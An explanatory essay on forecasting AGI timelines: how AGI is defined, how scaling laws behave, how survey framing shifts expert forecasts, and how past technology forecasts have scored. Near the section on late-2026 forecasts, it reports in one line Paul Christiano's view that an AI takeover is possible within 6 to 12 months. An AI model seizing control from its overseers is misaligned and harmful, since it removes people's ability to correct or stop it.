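# Forecasting AGI Timelines: Weighing Confident Predictions, Past Technology Booms and the Possible Failure of Scaling

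## What is being forecast, and why forecasters disagree

A forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) will match or exceed skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Governments, companies and individuals have plans that depend on the date, but forecasters' estimates differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work down. In a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, cited in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 of AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people. The estimates differ partly because forecasters rely on different evidence and partly because they answer different questions.

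### AGI and transformative AI

There is no agreed definition of AGI. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, which tests what AI models can do, traces an early definition to a 1997 paper on international security, which described AI usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels in 2023, from matching an unskilled person to outperforming every skilled person. Other definitions use economic thresholds instead of ability, either $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output.

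AI could cross these thresholds years apart. A profit target depends on prices and competition as well as on what the AI can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and applies the test batteries that psychologists use on people. This standard is much easier to check, but a system could do well on such tests and still fail at a project that takes a professional several months. METR's definition includes projects of that length. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster specifies which definition of AGI they are using.

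Transformative AI is a term about consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed version has three routes, any of which is enough:

- AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a change.
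- AI that can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment or wages in 2016.
- A technology built around AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the change.

The bar for calling AI "transformative" is very high. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* exists mainly to distinguish the term from looser talk of "transformative technologies" or a fourth industrial revolution.

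AI could be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science enormously, even if it lacks other human abilities. Conversely, very capable AI may change little while firms and regulators work out how to use it.

Late 2026 partly fits this second pattern. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October. METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Yet Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

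### A timeline is a distribution

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over possible arrival dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 8% in 2030, 6% in 2031 and 5% in 2032, and spreads the other 46% over later years and "never". Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. Her median, the date by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2032. Her 25th percentile, the date by which she gives it a one-in-four chance, comes early in 2029. If she sees a 12% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, her 90th percentile does not fall in this century.

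Each of those accurately summarizes the same belief, and a headline writer can pick any of them. The mode is usually earlier than the median because AGI cannot arrive in the past but can arrive arbitrarily late, which gives the distribution a long right tail.

Confusion between modes and medians has already led to misleading news reports. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario set around the year its authors considered most likely (their mode). At the time, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had a median of 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2031. When the group later published longer estimates, several newspapers compared the old mode with newer figures based on medians, which added the gap between mode and median to any real change in the forecasts. The group's post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*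 lists the errors. According to the same post, running a model once with every input set to its median can give a date quite different from the median of many simulated runs.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people should spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates rather than hold short or long timelines, because experts have looked at the evidence and still disagree. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, but according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, he cannot rule out its arrival within nine months. Karnofsky similarly thought in 2016 that very high uncertainty was the only defensible position, but he still put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

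Ord's advice is a good default for someone with no special knowledge, but it does not determine where the distribution should be centered. An analyst with good reason to trust one camp's methods over another's can reasonably narrow the range.

### Scaling and diminishing returns

Much of the case for early dates rests on scaling, which means improving AI by using more computing power ("compute"), data and training. The best-measured regularity in scaling concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. This average is called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model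 scores 0.69 on a token if it gave that token a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it gave it one quarter.

Researchers find that loss falls with compute roughly as a power law:

L = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

Here C is compute, a sets the size of the part of the loss that compute can reduce, and b sets how quickly that part shrinks. L₀ is a floor, which *Fast and Simplex* (2025) identifies with the entropy of natural text. A sentence often has several reasonable continuations, and no amount of training lets a model predict with certainty which one the writer chose. To fit the curve, researchers train many models that divide compute differently between model size and quantity of text. According to *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), they then keep only the lowest loss at each level of compute and fit the law to those values.

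The values L₀ = 1.5, a = 1 and b = 0.1 are round illustrative numbers, and the unit of compute is a first training run.

| Compute | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | |
| 10 | 2.29 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 2.13 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.90 | 0.10 |

Each step uses ten times as much compute as the one before and yields about four fifths as much improvement. Halving the distance to the floor takes 2^(1/b) times as much compute, or 1,024 times as much here. If b were 0.05, it would take about a million times as much.

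So the exponent matters a lot, and it is easy to get wrong. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits data from six models from the Pythia family, using model size in place of compute, and finds that leaving out the floor changes the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) points out that the straight line people often draw for a scaling law on logarithmic axes is an approximation that works only far above the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem, because the slope can differ from one range of experiments to another.

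According to *Fast and Simplex*, most published improvements in architecture and training shift the scaling curve without changing its exponent. They improve performance at a given level of compute, but each tenfold increase in compute still brings a smaller improvement than the last.

Diminishing returns in loss need not mean diminishing returns in usefulness. The formula predicts how well a model guesses text, but nobody has a comparable formula for which abilities appear at which loss. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point about OpenAI's published loss figures, saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). A forecaster can therefore extrapolate loss quite well and still have little idea when a model will be able to run a laboratory.

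### Four sources of recent progress

Pretraining is only one of the four drivers Todd names. It gives a model broad knowledge by training it to predict an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning then has the model attempt tasks, often ones with answers a program can check, and strengthens whatever led to success. Computation at the time of use lets a trained model work longer on a problem before it answers. Agent software, also called scaffolding or a harness, connects the model to tools and lets it carry out a task over many steps.

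A key question in judging whether scaling could fail is how much the other three depend on pretraining. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques make use of the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. In Raschka's similar account, pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. If that is right, a long stall in pretraining would eventually hold back the other three.

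But "eventually" could be a long time. OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase infers that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. However, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, though Ord suspects a measurement artefact.

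Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much AI progress comes from outside pretraining. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights and the same pretraining loss, scores on a general capability index still rose about half as fast as the best such models improved overall (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). He is unsure that the result carries over to the leading closed models. If it does, a halt in pretraining gains would slow AI progress considerably without stopping it, so forecasters should not take one flattening curve as a sign that all progress is about to end.

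### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters turn all this into a date in two broad ways. Those who take the outside view pick a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and look at how often and how quickly the outcome occurred. Those who take the inside view work from the technology itself: how fast compute is growing, what each of the four drivers adds, which abilities are still missing and how long they might take to develop.

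A very simple outside view treats each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or does not. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for cases with almost no other information, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials after n failures is m/(n + m + 1). Counting from 1956, when the field held its founding workshop, gives 70 failures by 2026 and a 12% chance of AGI within ten years. Counting from 2012, when deep neural networks began to dominate, gives 40%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* explains a more careful model of this type by the researcher Tom Davidson, who used three definitions of a trial and reached a central estimate of 8% by 2036. The method is appealing because it doesn't assume that anyone knows much about AI's inner workings, but its estimate depends heavily on which trials are counted.

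The inside view can use evidence that a count of years leaves out. A forecaster who knows that AI now speeds up AI research should not assume that AGI is only as likely to arrive in 2027 as it was in 1973. The weakness of the inside view is that its model cannot include obstacles nobody has thought of, so a detailed account of how AGI will arrive can be persuasive and still omit a step that takes ten years.

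For AGI, the two views conflict sharply. Technology booms have often delivered later than promised, even when the technology eventually worked, and AI has its own history of this. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes decades in which human-like intelligence proved elusive while machines got better at particular tasks such as chess. A forecaster who gives that history heavy weight will discount any confident date. But in October 2026 Todd scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Forecasters who focus on this recent record will be wary of discounting dates at all. Both groups rely on past cases, so appealing to "the outside view" does not settle the matter. They disagree about whether AI since about 2022 belongs with the earlier disappointments.

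Each group of forecasters also has its own possible biases. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that advises people on AI risk, points out that company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else but also need to raise money. Published AI researchers are a less selected group, but building algorithms is a different skill from predicting a whole field, and their survey answers shift by decades when the question changes from "all tasks" to "all occupations". People with excellent records of forecasting elections and wars earned them over short horizons and on familiar kinds of event. Forecasters who choose to work on AGI tend to take it seriously already. None of these biases shows that a group is wrong. They do not all point in the same direction, but averaging the groups will not reliably cancel them out.

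## Turning a confident prediction into a claim that can be checked

Before comparing or averaging forecasts, an analyst has to establish that they are about the same event. Public statements about AGI rarely make this clear. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Forecasters who give superintelligence a 2% chance and a 90% chance of arriving in 2027 can both agree with that, and neither has to admit a mistake if the year passes without it.

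To make a prediction checkable, write down five things:

1. **The event:** what the AI must do, how well and at what cost, and whether a private demonstration counts.
2. **The date:** a deadline, down to the day.
3. **The probability:** a number, or several numbers for several deadlines.
4. **The conditions:** anything that would cancel the forecast instead of proving it wrong.
5. **The judge:** the person, panel or measurement that decides whether the event has happened.

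The probability a forecaster states determines how much a miss should count against them. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by some deadline and another gives it 10%. If the deadline passes without AGI, the first forecaster gave that outcome a 10% chance and the second gave it 90%, so an analyst should shift the odds between them by a factor of nine toward the second. The analyst can't calculate that factor if the first forecaster said only that AGI "will probably" arrive.

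Some forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI progress assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and they call for a pause in the same post. A government making plans needs the unconditional probability, which accounts for the chance of a slowdown. If an event has a 60% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a slowdown is 20% likely, the unconditional chance is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. Someone also has to define "substantial" beforehand, because otherwise a forecaster could blame a miss on any delayed product launch.

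### One prediction, rewritten

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". This is fairly specific by the standards of the field, but it leaves most of the five items open.

The prediction is vaguest about the event. An AI can be better than almost all humans at contract law because almost no humans are lawyers, but being better than almost all contract lawyers is much harder. By late 2026, Amodei's supporters could make a fair case that AI had met the easier standard for work done at a computer. Meeting the harder one would come close to AGI. It is also unclear whether "almost all things" includes plumbing and nursing. Two months after Amodei's prediction, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across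 most disciplines by 2027, which is a third standard.

The deadline could be the end of 2026 or the end of 2027. It is fairer to hold him to the later date, so the prediction has not failed yet.

Amodei gave no probability. "Will" sounds like near-certainty, but a few months earlier, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the possible benefits of powerful AI, Amodei (2024) wrote that nobody can know the future "with any certainty or precision" and that he was aiming for "educated and useful guesses". Scoring him as if he had said 100% would be unfair. He might have meant 95% or 60%, and a miss would count much more heavily against a 95% forecast. The prediction also doesn't include any conditions or specify who would judge whether it came true.

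For the event, an analyst can borrow a definition from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The definition appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). With it, the prediction might read:

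> There is an 80% chance that by December 31, 2027, a company will sell an AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. This forecast is void if governments or companies halt the training of leading models for six months or more. A majority of a named expert panel, polled in January 2028, will decide whether it came true.

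The 80% is a placeholder, and only Amodei could supply the real figure. The rewrite is also stricter than his original sentence, in which he mentioned neither price nor public sale. Anyone who scores him against the rewrite should disclose that it is stricter.

### Tasks, occupations and 69 years

Careful definitions don't remove the problem, as the survey behind the 2047 median shows. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked one randomly chosen group when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

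The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and tried to name one of the last jobs to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or ignored the instruction about adoption.

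At least one later summary omits that instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains the later date by saying that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the researchers had told respondents the opposite.

A second framing effect comes from the form of the answer requested. Half the respondents gave the number of years until an event would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the raw answers for all tasks. Among respondents asked for a number of years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. Among those asked for a probability, the median was 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. Nobody knows which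 form gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally.

The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. The mean answer for how many years until automating all occupations would be 50% likely was about 780,000, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Adamczewski avoids this by taking medians, though he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. He also merges tasks and occupations into one distribution, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same questionnaire can therefore produce headline dates of 2047, 2073 and 2116. Adamczewski found that the press and other writers had reported the tasks figure far more widely than the occupations figure. He recommends giving a range rather than a single year, which seems right.

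All these predicted dates are now outdated. The same respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, but it was solving important open problems within about three. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024. According to its *FAQ*, the group has kept the questions almost identical from year to year to measure changes in opinion. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, it summarized the new results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But even those answers are about two years old.

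### Forecasting the event or forecasting the panel

LEAP's organizers had a different wording problem when they chose who would judge the outcome. In 2025 they described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The organizers reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

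*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the panelists had answered a different question. They had forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

Nobody can work out a panelist's probability of rapid progress from the vote share she predicts, because panelists with different probabilities can predict the same share. Suppose one panelist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. She expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't, so her expected vote share is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%. Another panelist thinks rapid progress is 40% likely, but he expects only 40% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. His expected vote share is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10%, which is also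 22%.

The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The correction didn't change the data, though at least one panelist later said he had misread the question, and others may have too. "Most closely matches" is also a weak test, because panelists must choose the nearest of three scenarios even if none fits well.

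The organizers had a good reason to involve the panel, because they wanted to score the forecasts in 2030, when people may still disagree about which scenario came true. A better design would ask each panelist for their own probability of the event and also for a prediction of the panel's verdict, which the organizers can score.

In April and May 2026, LEAP avoided part of the problem by asking panelists for the probability that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Their answers are real probabilities, though of the panel's verdict rather than of AGI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's post describes the event in two ways. The main text uses the 90th-percentile definition above, while a footnote refers to a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's standard is harder to meet, at least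 on the quality of the work.

### The title of *AI 2027*

A date can mislead even when the event is well defined. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to the foreword of *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that the year in the title was their mode, not their median.

The year in the title is 2027 partly because that was Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. His median moved to 2028 shortly before publication, but the group decided that redating a nearly finished scenario wasn't worth the work. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group had tried to write what it thought most likely, adding that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

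By confusing the mode with the median, newspapers overstated the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast by about a year. By January 2026 his median for AGI had reached the end of 2030, about two and a half years later than at publication, but the delay looks a year longer when measured from the title year. According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* also took the default date on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view, when it came from Lifland's settings.

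The newspapers made errors, but the authors share the blame because they put the mode in the title and the medians in a footnote. Most readers will assume that a year in a title is the date the authors expect.

### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists roughly when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they also describe it as able to automate all white-collar work. The first definition covers only AI research, so AI could meet it well before AGI arrives. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because it depends on an all-or-nothing choice that companies may never face.

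Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, as a public advocate of multi-decade timelines. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
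| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

Other forecasts from the same month are harder to place in such a table. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. A takeover is a different event from AGI, and the word "potential" doesn't specify a probability.

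Part of the spread in forecasts comes from different definitions. The 2027 date from Lifland's group is for automating AI research, while Erdil's 2040 date is for automating everything, so the two can't be compared directly. Their forecasts for AI better than human experts are closer. Erdil put about a 20% chance on such a system arriving before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Lifland's group gives 35–65% with a deadline one year earlier. That is still a large disagreement, but both take seriously the possibility of such a system within the next few years.

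Differences in definition explain less of the gap with LEAP. An AI that beat top experts inside one company in late 2027 would not meet LEAP's definition until the company sold it at an acceptable price. That could add months or a few years, but hardly two decades. The LEAP panelists also answered before METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, the estimate that most influenced Lifland's group. Some panelists may have changed their forecasts since, but the rest of the gap is probably a real disagreement about the technology.

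### From "if it happens" to "when"

The LEAP dates in the table need one more adjustment. The institute's own heading gives a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050, but 2050 is the median only for futures in which the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives those futures 80%. To find the unconditional chance by any date, multiply the conditional chance by 0.8:

| Date | Chance if AGI is agreed to exist before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
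|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional median is the date at which the last column reaches 50%. At that date, the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between those years, the median falls in about 2057. If the chance per year declines over the period, the median falls slightly earlier. Leaving out the condition makes the experts' median look about seven years earlier than it is.

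Even 2057 is an approximation, because the 80% is the median of one set of answers, the dates are medians of others, and the median panelist may differ between sets. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI this century at 100%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 90%, 20% and 50%, respectively. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives unconditional chances of 90%, 16% and 25%, with a median of 25%. If the conditional answers had been 50%, 90% and 20%, both medians would be the same, but the median unconditional chance would be 50%.

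The institute could avoid the approximation by multiplying each panelist's own answers first and taking the median afterwards.

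## How accurate past technology forecasts have been

Once a prediction is precise enough to check, an analyst can ask how often similar predictions have come true. Researchers who checked old technology forecasts have reported hit rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap comes from differences in how they scored the forecasts, so no single figure gives the chance that an AGI forecast is right.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

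In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), eight experts rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant it might still happen, and a 4 or 5 meant it was a mistake. About 45% of the forecasts passed, which required an average rating of 2 or lower. This was a strict test, since a forecast failed if seven experts gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3.

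The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest rated. About 80% of the computing and communications forecasts passed, while no other field did better than 50%.

Kahn and Wiener apparently expected a far better result. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. This is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, found a clue to its meaning in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the items on the main list above 83%. Untrained people answering general-knowledge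 questions are better calibrated than Kahn and Wiener were. When they say they are 90% sure, they are right 70–80% of the time.

### Getting the date right

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon before or after the predicted date. By that rule, Amodei's January 2025 prediction for the end of 2027 would be correct if the AI he predicted arrived between about February 2027 and November 2028.

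They tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did best overall, particularly at predicting when something would happen, while experts did best at predicting whether it would happen. According to the summary in Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time and longer ones 14%.

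A follow-up study by one of the same researchers did not reproduce the effect of the horizon. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the 30% rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents covering economics and population as well as technology. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 14% in the earlier study, so the lower figure may reflect which forecasts the first team happened to collect.

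Mullins again found that quantitative trend analysis beat expert opinion, with success rates of 48% and 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general.

Both studies also found that forecasts erred early about as often as late, which contradicts the common belief that technology always arrives behind schedule. But Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that eventually happened, which leaves out the most overoptimistic forecasts, those for technologies that never arrived.

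### Why the hit rates differ

Kott and Perconti reported the highest score, an average of 0.76. They gathered 81 forecasts, most from the 1990s, of what military technology would be like in 2020. Their sources included a war novel and a think-tank report. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts, with partial credit allowed.

Several of the study's rules made forecasts more likely to count as correct. Kott and Perconti dropped statements too vague to judge, and they counted a technology as available if any developed country had a fully tested prototype, even if no army used it. Some forecasts were also negative, such as one that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. But Kott and Perconti also made forecasts harder to get right by deleting caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which turned cautious statements into flat predictions.

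The treatment of dates matters just as much. Kott and Perconti used a deadline, so early arrival counted as success, and Albright's judges did much the same. Here is how the two kinds of rule would treat a forecast made in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2020:

| Actual arrival | Deadline rule | 30% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Correct | Wrong |
| 2015 | Correct | Correct |
| 2025 | Wrong | Correct |

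A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend on who judges it. In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a long list of predictions about the world of 2009. Reviews he commissioned rated 102 of 108 correct. For *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), nine volunteers assessed 172 statements from the same book, allowing two extra years for them to come true, and rated 42% as true or weakly true. That may still be a good score, because many of the predictions were quite specific.

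Vague forecasts leave even more room for judgment. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast is true if "wide" means thousands of people, but not if it means billions. Other forecasts are clear, but nobody can find the data to check them. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 forecasts, and 152 of those 435 (35%) succeeded. The success rate for all 761 would have been 20% if every unverified forecast had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded.

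Even if a set of forecasts were scored perfectly, the results would be hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the forecasts were, because anyone can get a high score by predicting things that are nearly certain. Muehlhauser looked for a large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided these problems and found none. The studies also leave out technologies that arrived without anyone in the sample predicting them, as Kott and Perconti acknowledge. *Futurism's Track Record*, a set of impressions from reading old predictions, suggests that this kind of error is common. In its account, futurists were often right about what would become feasible but too early on the date, while respectable opinion greatly underestimated what would become feasible.

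Forecasts about information technology have scored higher than others under different scoring rules. Albright found this for computing, and Fye and colleagues later found it for computers and robotics. Kott and Perconti reported average scores of 0.87 for technologies that collect or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Albright suggests that computing forecasts did better because computing was already following steady trends in cost and performance by 1967.

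### The first AI forecasts

The founders of AI forecast its progress poorly. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College, the workshop that began the field. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They thought ten well-chosen people could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in two months.

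Armstrong and colleagues consider this a reasonable plan for its time. The organizers knew computers as well as anyone, divided the problem sensibly and could point to earlier successes. But they wrongly assumed that whatever people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, would also be easy for a machine. It took more than 60 years to build machines that use language fluently.

Herbert Simon, another pioneer, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1960 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines can also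 do, so Simon may have meant the prediction literally.

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his forecast back 16 years, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

In 1970 *Life* magazine published the most extreme prediction of the period, quoting Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The quotation may have been invented, since Minsky denied saying it and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". In 1967 Minsky had written that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was also wrong but much less extreme.

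Many of their colleagues were more cautious. Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organizers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. AGI still did not exist in 2022, 50 years after the survey, so the largest group was right.

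The best-known sceptic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI. In a 1965 RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that existing programs could not handle ambiguous language or use context as people do. He also described a repeating cycle in AI research of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty. He was right about all of this, and governments cut funding for AI within a decade.

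Dreyfus went wrong when he asked what could be done at the time towards building intelligent machines and answered, "Nothing directly". Muehlhauser reads his attacks on "digital computers" as attacks on the programming methods of the 1960s, and on that reading Dreyfus was largely right. Armstrong and colleagues take the words at face value and call them overconfident. Dreyfus's evidence gave him good reason to think that one approach to AI would stall, but it could not rule out approaches that nobody had developed yet.

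### The database of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range.

"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan. The paper did find that people favored dates 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Both groups' predictions also resembled the 15 that had already failed.

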